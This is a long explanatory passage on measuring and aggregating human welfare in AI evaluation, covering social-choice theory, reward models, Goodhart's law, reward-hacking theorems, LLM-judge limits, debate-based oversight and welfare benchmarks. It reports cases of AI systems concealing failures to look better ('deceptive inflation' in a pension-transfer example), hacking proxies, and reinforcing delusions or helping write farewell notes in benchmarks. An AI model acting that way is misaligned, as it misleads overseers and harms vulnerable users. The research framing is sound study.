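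Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when welfare is measured in numbers, if each person's scale has its own unit and zero. Using numbers to avoid the result therefore depends on comparing welfare between people, which many economists have considered impossible or meaningless. Endriss also doubts such comparisons, noting that it may not be reasonable to say that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie.

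### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts a few conditions about risk has to measure social welfare by adding up individuals' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates his theorem and uses it to justify reward models that add up users' utilities. The first condition is that each person's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of rational choice. A person's utilities are then numbers that describe how much they want each outcome, and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The second condition is that society's preferences follow the same axioms and treat everyone alike. The third is that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is.

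The last condition implies that society's value for a gamble depends only on the individuals' utilities. Because both society's value and these utilities change in proportion to the probabilities, society's value must be a weighted sum of the utilities. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal, which means choosing A in the three-person example.

Sen raised the main objection, which is that these utilities may not measure welfare. They come from choices between gambles, so they also reflect how people feel about risk. A cautious person might take a guaranteed £300 over a coin flip for £1,000, while a bolder one would refuse anything below £500. Their utilities for £300 differ, even if the money would improve their lives equally. Harsanyi's theorem shows that society should add up these utilities, but it takes a further argument to show that the sum measures people's total welfare.

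Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the conditions on society's preferences. If two patients need the same kidney equally, giving it to the first patient is exactly as good as flipping a coin when judged by the sum of their welfare. Many people think the coin flip is better because it gives both a chance.

### Life-years as a common unit

Governments have to make decisions before philosophers agree on how to compare people's welfare, so they have adopted working units. Chen and Hooker note that health applications often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. For example, ten years at a quality of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. England's health service uses the cost per QALY to help decide which drugs to fund.

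Critics object that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) put disabled people at a disadvantage. If a permanent disability lowers someone's quality weight to 0.6, extending that person's life by ten years gains 6 QALYs, while doing the same for a person in full health gains 10. A system that maximised QALYs would save the person in full health first, even if both valued their lives equally.

The well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY) covers more than health. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, so advice that lifted fifty people by two points for a year would be worth 100 WELLBYs. The British Treasury accepts the measure for appraising public policy. An evaluator could use it to compare help with debt and help with loneliness, whose benefits quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) mostly miss. But adding up WELLBYs assumes that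 a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, and that people use the scale in the same way. If one person's 6 means the same as another's 8, the total combines scores measured in different units.

Both units at least let people see and dispute the exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. An LLM judge that only decides which outcome is better overall applies its own exchange rate without stating it, and experiments have found that language models value the lives of different groups unequally.

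### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who use a reward model to train a chatbot also combine many people's interests, usually without choosing a rule. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually assumes that everyone's comparisons come from a single set of rewards *r*, one for each answer:

probability that a beats b = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

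The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise, as if one person were answering somewhat carelessly. In practice, people disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when they do, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative.

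Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a reward model fitted as well as possible ranks answers by their win rates in the data. With such a fit, the win rate the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the answer's actual win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. A reward model fitted to the 23 voters above would therefore put C first, and whoever trained it might never learn that other reasonable rules would have chosen A or B.

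Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of welfare from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 3.2 points. But 80% of users prefer answers that omit it, so training on users' preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

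With the Borda count, the reward model still ranks answers in the same order as average welfare if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover that order from such comparisons, however many it has, because a vote for one answer doesn't show how much the voter cares.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain what changes in practice. Many developers first reduce several people's votes on a pair of answers to the majority's choice. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Adding near-copies of one answer to the candidates can change the rewards of the others. Real reward models also have to generalise from shared features of the answers,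 so they can rank an answer above one that every rater preferred to it.

### How much average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that average welfare may be only half of what was possible. In their model, each user's welfare from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and users choose between answers with some randomness. A parameter β measures how reliably they choose the answer that is better for them.

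If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. If people would choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so average welfare can fall to 43% of what was possible.

A small minority with a lot at stake can cause such a loss. Suppose 19% of users get 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81% get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. With β at 4.6, the special answer wins 99% of its comparisons among the minority and about 39% among the majority, or half overall. Comparisons between any two other answers are also even, so the data don't show which answer is special. Yet the special answer gives an average welfare of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other.

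RLHF can do worse than this limit. For β of 4.6, Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst case is between 2.34 and 5.5. Developers also usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

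Later work makes the exponential result less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced it to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. They found that without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps the rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. Developers can often reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own answers, but the 2.34 limit would remain because it comes from relying on comparisons.

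These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that users of real chatbots lose this much welfare. But the results apply directly to evaluators like Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between chatbots. Its top-ranked chatbot could therefore serve the average user less well than a lower-ranked one.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose and state the rule for combining people's judgments. In one version, each member of a jury ranks the same answers, a published voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. Developers then simulate ratings from a representative population and combine them with a social welfare function such as the sum or the product. The second version can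 reflect how strongly people feel, but it needs ratings that mean the same thing for everyone.

The choice of rule also affects whether people answer honestly. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer uses the average, the third rater can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to the score she wanted. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 6 whatever she reports. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people reasons to misreport.

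The developer needs data that can support whichever rule it chooses. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is sharply split, so it isn't enough for maximin or the product. Two comparisons per person are enough for any social welfare function, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

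Developers may also know something about who their users are. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the best possible guarantee to every group of users that a developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Their method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Such a method could help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but only if somebody named them as a group in advance.

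### People outside the conversation

Every rule so far assumes that someone has already decided whose welfare to include. Chen and Hooker list the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the wider community as possible stakeholders in a mortgage decision, but consider only the applicants "for simplicity". Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone an AI system affects. Since nobody can ask everyone, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

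Leaving someone out can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the first two people in the earlier example are a landlord and his business partner, who ask a chatbot how to get a tenant to leave, and the third is the tenant. A gives the landlord and his partner 10 each and B gives them 6 each, so if the evaluator counts only those two, the sum, maximin and the product all favour A. If it also counts the tenant, maximin and the product favour B.

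An LLM judge could list everyone a piece of advice affects before scoring it. But when a landlord asks for advice about a tenant, the judge would know the tenant only through the landlord's description, and the landlord may not have mentioned that she has two children or has paid her rent on time for nine years.

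## Theorems about imperfect measures and imperfect judges

A developer who has decided whose welfare counts and how to combine it still has to work with scores that only approximate the combined welfare. Researchers have proved several results about what happens when someone relies on such a score. The proofs are sound, but real evaluators may not meet their assumptions.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

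| Variant | What goes wrong | Welfare example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses lucky errors | A hospital buys the top scorer of ten similar chatbots, which partly had luck with the test cases |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values | Slightly warmer replies help lonely users, but the warmest possible replies are flattery |
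| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Contented users write cheerful messages, so a chatbot asks everyone to sign off cheerfully |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A company that knows the regulator's rubric trains its chatbot to use the phrases the judge looks for |

The variants often occur together. The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it is unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error.

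### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a developer generates 100 replies to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the reply's effect on the user's welfare plus an independent error. The effect and the error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning reply has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Welfare and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any score. The winner's expected welfare is therefore only 1.77.

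A developer who took the score at face value would think the reply twice as good as it is. Selection has still helped, since a random reply would have averaged 0, although a perfect judge would have found one worth 2.51. Selecting harder helps too: the best of 10,000 replies has an expected welfare of 2.72. If the error has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the result for 100 replies is

expected welfare = 2.51/√(1 + σ²)

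*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". In this example, that means halving every score, which corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the same reply in first place. A Bayesian correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, for instance because the judge is less reliable on medical questions than on budgeting.

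### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much less rare under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how much this difference matters.

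One way to select replies is to keep only those that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises indefinitely, the average welfare of the remaining replies grows without limit if welfare has no upper limit and the errors are independent of welfare and have light enough tails. If the errors are heavy-tailed and welfare has much lighter tails, the average falls back to that of all replies, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, would call this the weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless. They reserve the strong form for cases where further optimisation does harm, and proved that which form occurs also depends on the tails.

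This is because, when welfare and error are both normally distributed, a reply that scores 10 most likely got 5 points from each. Getting all 10 from either alone would be far rarer. When errors are heavy-tailed, a reply that scores 10 is most likely an ordinary one with a huge error.

As a crude illustration, suppose that one reply in a thousand triggers a fault in the judge that adds between 0 and 1,000 points to the reply's score. Most batches of 100 contain no such reply, so picking the best of 100 still gives an expected welfare of about 1.6. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the one with the largest fault almost always scores highest, so selecting from the larger batch reduces expected welfare to roughly 0.

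Developers who train on a reward model usually penalise the trained model for departing from the original, partly to prevent such failures. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can't guarantee protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before in 999 of 1,000 conversations and, in the other, give a reply that scores 10,000 because of an error. Its average score would rise by about 10, but the penalty and the change in welfare would both be tiny. The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might never find them.

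Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small open reward models, using random text, ordinary chatbot replies and a search for text with extreme scores. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though the search covered a minute fraction of possible texts. Capping the score also prevents the catastrophe, and a rubric score is capped because no answer can earn more than all the positive points. But some replies may affect welfare far more than a capped score can show. A reply that talks someone out of suicide could matter more than a thousand replies that help with a budget, yet may score about the same as one of them.

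Even if a judge's errors are light-tailed, its highest scores may not go to the best replies when the errors depend on the quality of the reply. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad replies exactly but is noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet however high the threshold is set, the replies that score above it are mostly mediocre ones the judge overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why researchers have seen results worsen when they train too hard on a reward model. I find the assumption of independence more worrying than the assumption of light tails, since a judge's mistakes about advice are probably related to how good the advice is.

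### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can be imperfect but always safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy value than another but a lower expected true value. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy value never lowers the expected true value.

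Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is harmless if every plan either includes a room or leaves it out, because no plan with a higher proxy score is worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

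Even the harmless omission becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and scores 0. Cleaning the attic half the time scores higher, at 0.5 on average, but is worth only 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite environment of the kind they study, if a system can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the proxy or the true value is the same for every policy. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered.

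Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a developer who trains one on a welfare score should expect the score to be hackable. A hospital choosing between three finished chatbots is in a better position, because any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. But to find that proxy, the hospital would need to know a good deal about the true ranking.

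Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is negligible or no training process would ever reach the policies concerned. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if this leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. For a chatbot, the base policy could be last year's model, and the test would be whether the new model leaves users worse off.

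### Leaving out something people care about

Under stronger assumptions, optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to end badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where people care about several goods and always want more of each. An AI system maximises a proxy that counts only some of the goods.

Two goods are enough to show the effect. Suppose a tutoring chatbot influences how a student divides ten free hours a week between studying with it (*x*) and seeing friends (*y*), and that

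welfare = log₂(x) + log₂(y)

Doubling the time spent on either adds one point, and halving it takes one away. The proxy counts only hours of study.

| Hours of study (the proxy) | Hours with friends | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −3.3 |

The student gains at first because they had been studying too little. Welfare peaks at five hours of each, returns to its starting level at eight hours of study, and then falls without limit while the proxy keeps rising. Anyone who evaluated the chatbot in the first few weeks might have seen the proxy and the student's welfare rise together.

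Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, this happens whichever goods the proxy counts and however the system maximises it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each good has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate the result with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. For every pair of these goods they used as the proxy, optimisation eventually left the total lower than at the start.

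The result fails if something protects the omitted good. If the student's family insists on three hours a week with friends, study stops at seven hours and welfare ends at 4.4, still above where it began. The result also fails without diminishing returns, because if welfare were simply *x* + *y*, moving hours from one to the other would change nothing. A system that had to leave every omitted good unchanged would also do no harm, but nobody has a reliable way to enforce that for a long and partly unknown list of goods.

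People can also revise the proxy as they go. A developer who noticed that the student had reached five hours of each could stop there, because another hour of study would now do more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular revisions can keep welfare rising, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision. The developer must also know which goods matter most at each point, and a company that runs a tutoring chatbot rarely knows how often its users see their friends.

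*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems whose objectives include all the goods people care about, and finds conditions under which a proxy can still lead to catastrophe.

### A judge no better than the model it assesses

Experts' verdicts, or labels, are expensive, so developers would like to use an LLM judge to reduce the number they need. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how large this reduction can be in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

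Using the judge alone is risky, even if it is usually right. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and scores models by how often their answers match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it matches the judge on 85 questions and scores 85%. The true figures are 85% for A and 95% for B. The judge ranks B lower because B correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

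Even a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can misestimate a model's success rate by as much as 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, two models would have to differ by more than 30 points before anyone could be sure which was better.

Researchers can remove the bias by having experts label a sample of the answers, measuring the judge's average error on the sample, and subtracting it. How many labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The number of labels needed can fall by at most a factor of

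1/(1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model being assessed succeeds. The judge can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 2. A study that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

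For example, suppose a model succeeds in 90 cases out of 100, and a judge catches all ten failures but also flags ten good answers. The judge is right in 90 cases out of 100, yet half of its alarms are false. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and the number of labels needed falls from 1,000 to about 556.

On two established benchmarks, the possible reduction stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model. Letting the judge express its uncertainty helped somewhat, but the limit still held when the model was better than the judge.

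The proof assumes that experts label a random sample and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. Whether the limit matters for welfare depends on what the judge has to decide. Checking whether a reply asked about emergency savings is much easier than giving good debt advice, but predicting whether the advice will leave a particular user better off may be no easier.

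### Looking good and being good

Sometimes nobody can supply a correct label, because the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled people who compare records of an AI system's work. Each person forms a belief about what happened and prefers the record that seems better given that belief. With enough comparisons, standard training produces a system that maximises how good its work looks.

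Suppose an AI agent tries to transfer someone's pension and fails. The person loses 3 points of welfare if the agent reports the failure, and 4 if it conceals the failure, because they then find out too late. If the log doesn't mention the pension, the evaluator infers that the agent probably never tried, which would cause no loss, and assigns a 10% probability to a concealed failure. The expected loss is then only 0.4 points, compared with 3 for a log that admits the failure. The honest log would be rated better only if the evaluator assigned concealment a probability above 75%.

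Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the alternative partly because people overestimate it more. They contrast it with overjustification, where the system gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. For example, an agent that had transferred the pension successfully might make its user read forty pages of proof.

They proved that at least one of these must occur whenever the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, assuming that the same events always produce the same record. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and real value must be larger. That gap is overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

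An LLM judge that reads only a transcript is in much the same position as these evaluators. It can rate a reply about a loan as prudent because the user never mentioned that their job was at risk.

Developers could try to allow for what evaluators believe. If they knew those beliefs exactly, they could sometimes work out the true values from people's comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed them, so no number of comparisons can show how much people would mind. Lang and colleagues tried the approach in four cases where standard training had failed, using simulated evaluators, whose beliefs are much easier to know than those of real ones. It found the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck.

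### Debate and critique

The main response to these limits is to give a weak judge help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, the honest side should win. In the pension example, an opponent with access to the full record would have a reason to mention the failed transfer.

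Some debate protocols have proven guarantees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes one that ensures the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computing, while a dishonest side gains nothing from having vastly more. These guarantees depend on the judge correctly checking the part of the argument that decides the matter. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw, a problem a later protocol tries to reduce. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, dishonest debaters may be able to exploit them.

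The latest large test gives some support for using debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that used weighted voting did best, at 65.3%. These are real gains, but with two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

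Debate helped AI judges much less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges did better with a critic, which may agree or disagree with a proposed answer, than with an opponent that has to disagree. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism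 instead of summarising it. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit of multiple rounds of argument.

The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average but made two stronger judges less accurate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

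All of these tests used questions with known answers. A critic could point out that an AI giving advice about a loan didn't ask for the interest rate. But neither the critic nor its opponent knows whether the user will still have a job in six months, so a longer debate won't help the judge find out.

### The size of the errors

These theorems don't determine how large a real evaluator's errors are. In the best-of-100 example, expected welfare was 1.77 because the errors varied exactly as much as welfare did. If their standard deviation were half as large, expected welfare would be 2.24, close to the 2.51 that a perfect judge would achieve. If it were three times as large, expected welfare would be 0.79, and most of the benefit of selection would be gone. The theorems also don't determine the shape of the errors' tails, how much the errors depend on the quality of the advice, or how often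 a judge catches a failure that an expert would catch. Researchers can learn these things only by testing evaluators on real cases.

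## Benchmarks that score AI behaviour for its effect on people

Since 2023, researchers have built several benchmarks that score AI behaviour by its likely effect on people. Some cover everyday conversation, others cover people in a mental health crisis, and a few cover systems that allocate work or act on someone's behalf. On ImpactBench, for example, a chatbot that writes a student's whole essay on request fails even though it followed its instructions perfectly, because students who hand over their work tend to learn less.

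### ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based their standard on research into how AI use affects people. Some of this research suggests that students who rely on a chatbot without guidance learn less and think less critically, while systems that prompt students to reason can strengthen their judgement. They therefore classed guiding a student towards their own solution as desirable and doing the task for them as harmful. They sorted the 809 metrics into 14 subareas, such as learning, privacy and social relationships, within three overlapping domains: psychological, physical and social.

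The ten models' pass rates varied widely between subareas. The table uses figures from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

| Area | Desirable behaviour present | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
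| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning came last on both counts. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. In another, a model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told them to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer. A judge that saw only the first reply in each conversation would have passed both models.

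In physical health, the models usually gave useful information but also offered diagnoses and recommended medication without a clinician's oversight. Whether that is harmful depends on what other care a person can get. Acting on a chatbot's guess may harm someone who can see a doctor tomorrow but help someone who can't afford one, and the metric treats both cases the same way.

Some of the lowest scores may reflect the criteria as much as the models' behaviour. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. Ending every reply with a question may be a way to keep a lonely user talking, but good listeners also ask questions. The models avoided pet names and terms of endearment 13.3% of the time, which is easier to interpret.

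Models treated teenagers and adults much the same on average, with some worrying exceptions. With teenagers, they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence.

The models' rankings depend on how much each kind of behaviour counts. ImpactBench has 460 desirable and 349 harmful behaviours. Suppose model X shows the desirable behaviour in 76% of cases and avoids the harmful behaviour in 45%, while model Y scores 66% and 57%. If every behaviour counts equally, X leads by 62.6% to 62.1%. If the two kinds of behaviour count equally, Y leads by 61.5% to 60.5%. Either weighting is reasonable, but the first favours helpfulness only because the suite contains more desirable behaviours than harmful ones.

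The real models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harm but by only 15.9 in being helpful. Harm avoidance therefore strongly affects any overall ranking, even one that weights the two equally. When the researchers changed the weights of the source benchmarks and left out each benchmark in turn, the broad groups of models stayed the same, but some models ranked next to each other swapped places. The researchers decline to name a best model, which seems right. A school could use the results to avoid a model in the weakest group, but they aren't a good reason to choose the fourth model over the fifth.

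Experts mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts but had more doubts about the test scenarios. They reviewed about a tenth of the suite and rated 75.9% of those scenarios good or very good tests of their metrics. For the remaining quarter, a correct verdict may be weak evidence about the behaviour the metric is named after.

### People in crisis

Researchers simulate suicidal users because it would be unethical to test an unproven chatbot on real ones. For a mental health evaluation published in August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases.

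LLM judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, such as helping a user write fiction about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user.

Newer models reinforced delusions or mania much less often. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce also found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they more often helped users reach other people for support.

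Because the models faced the same simulated users, a judge's errors could explain a fall of this size only if those errors strongly favoured newer models. The comparison may also not reflect what most people experienced with the older models, because Transluce could test these only through the developers' programming interface, and the consumer apps most people had used may have behaved differently. A model at 36% would still reinforce the delusion in more than one conversation in three.

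Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, some models still helped write farewell notes to loved ones. A rubric that rewards clear, well-organised help could give such a reply a high score.

*K-Bench* (2026) also reaches a favourable verdict on current models, concluding that they can perform "remarkably well" in conversations with simulated patients. These patients reveal their risk gradually, over as many as 20 turns, and the risks include domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. A month later, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. Both findings can be true because recognising a crisis and referring someone to help are different behaviours. An overall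 score that combines them could look good even if the chatbots were poor at making referrals.

A ranking may also separate models whose scores don't really differ. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians picked out 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that several AI companies cite when they release models. Three LLM judges from different companies then scored 20 models. The top models were statistically tied, so their scores don't show which one is best.

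Most of these tests concentrate on emergencies, but people also ask chatbots about stress, difficult relationships and how to support a friend. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover this wider range. It has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026).

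Criteria written for a particular conversation can reflect what that user needs better than a general instruction to be supportive. But each expert still has to judge what would help from the conversation alone, without learning what the person did next. OpenAI is also setting a test for its own products. Outsiders can rerun the published benchmark, but the company still influences what counts as a good answer.

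### Seven dimensions in one score

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which is meant to score how well AI supports a person's whole life. It has seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The researchers added faith, citing findings by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, that people active in a church tend to flourish more. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

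The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Most have a fixed correct answer and come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, moral scenarios and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, and LLM judges acting as experts in each dimension score the replies. A model can therefore raise its health score by knowing anatomy, even if it gives poor health advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions mainly reflects what was available.

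The researchers combine the scores for the seven dimensions using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring of the 28 models they tested in 2025, scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning, 83 for health, 88 for finances and 43 for faith. Its overall score was 72. The researchers set a target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

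Under this rule, a very weak dimension lowers the overall score much more than a moderately weak one does. The next table shows how o3's overall score would change if only its faith score were different.

| Faith score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (actual) | 73 | 72 |
| 10 | 69 | 58 |
| 0 | 67 | 0 |

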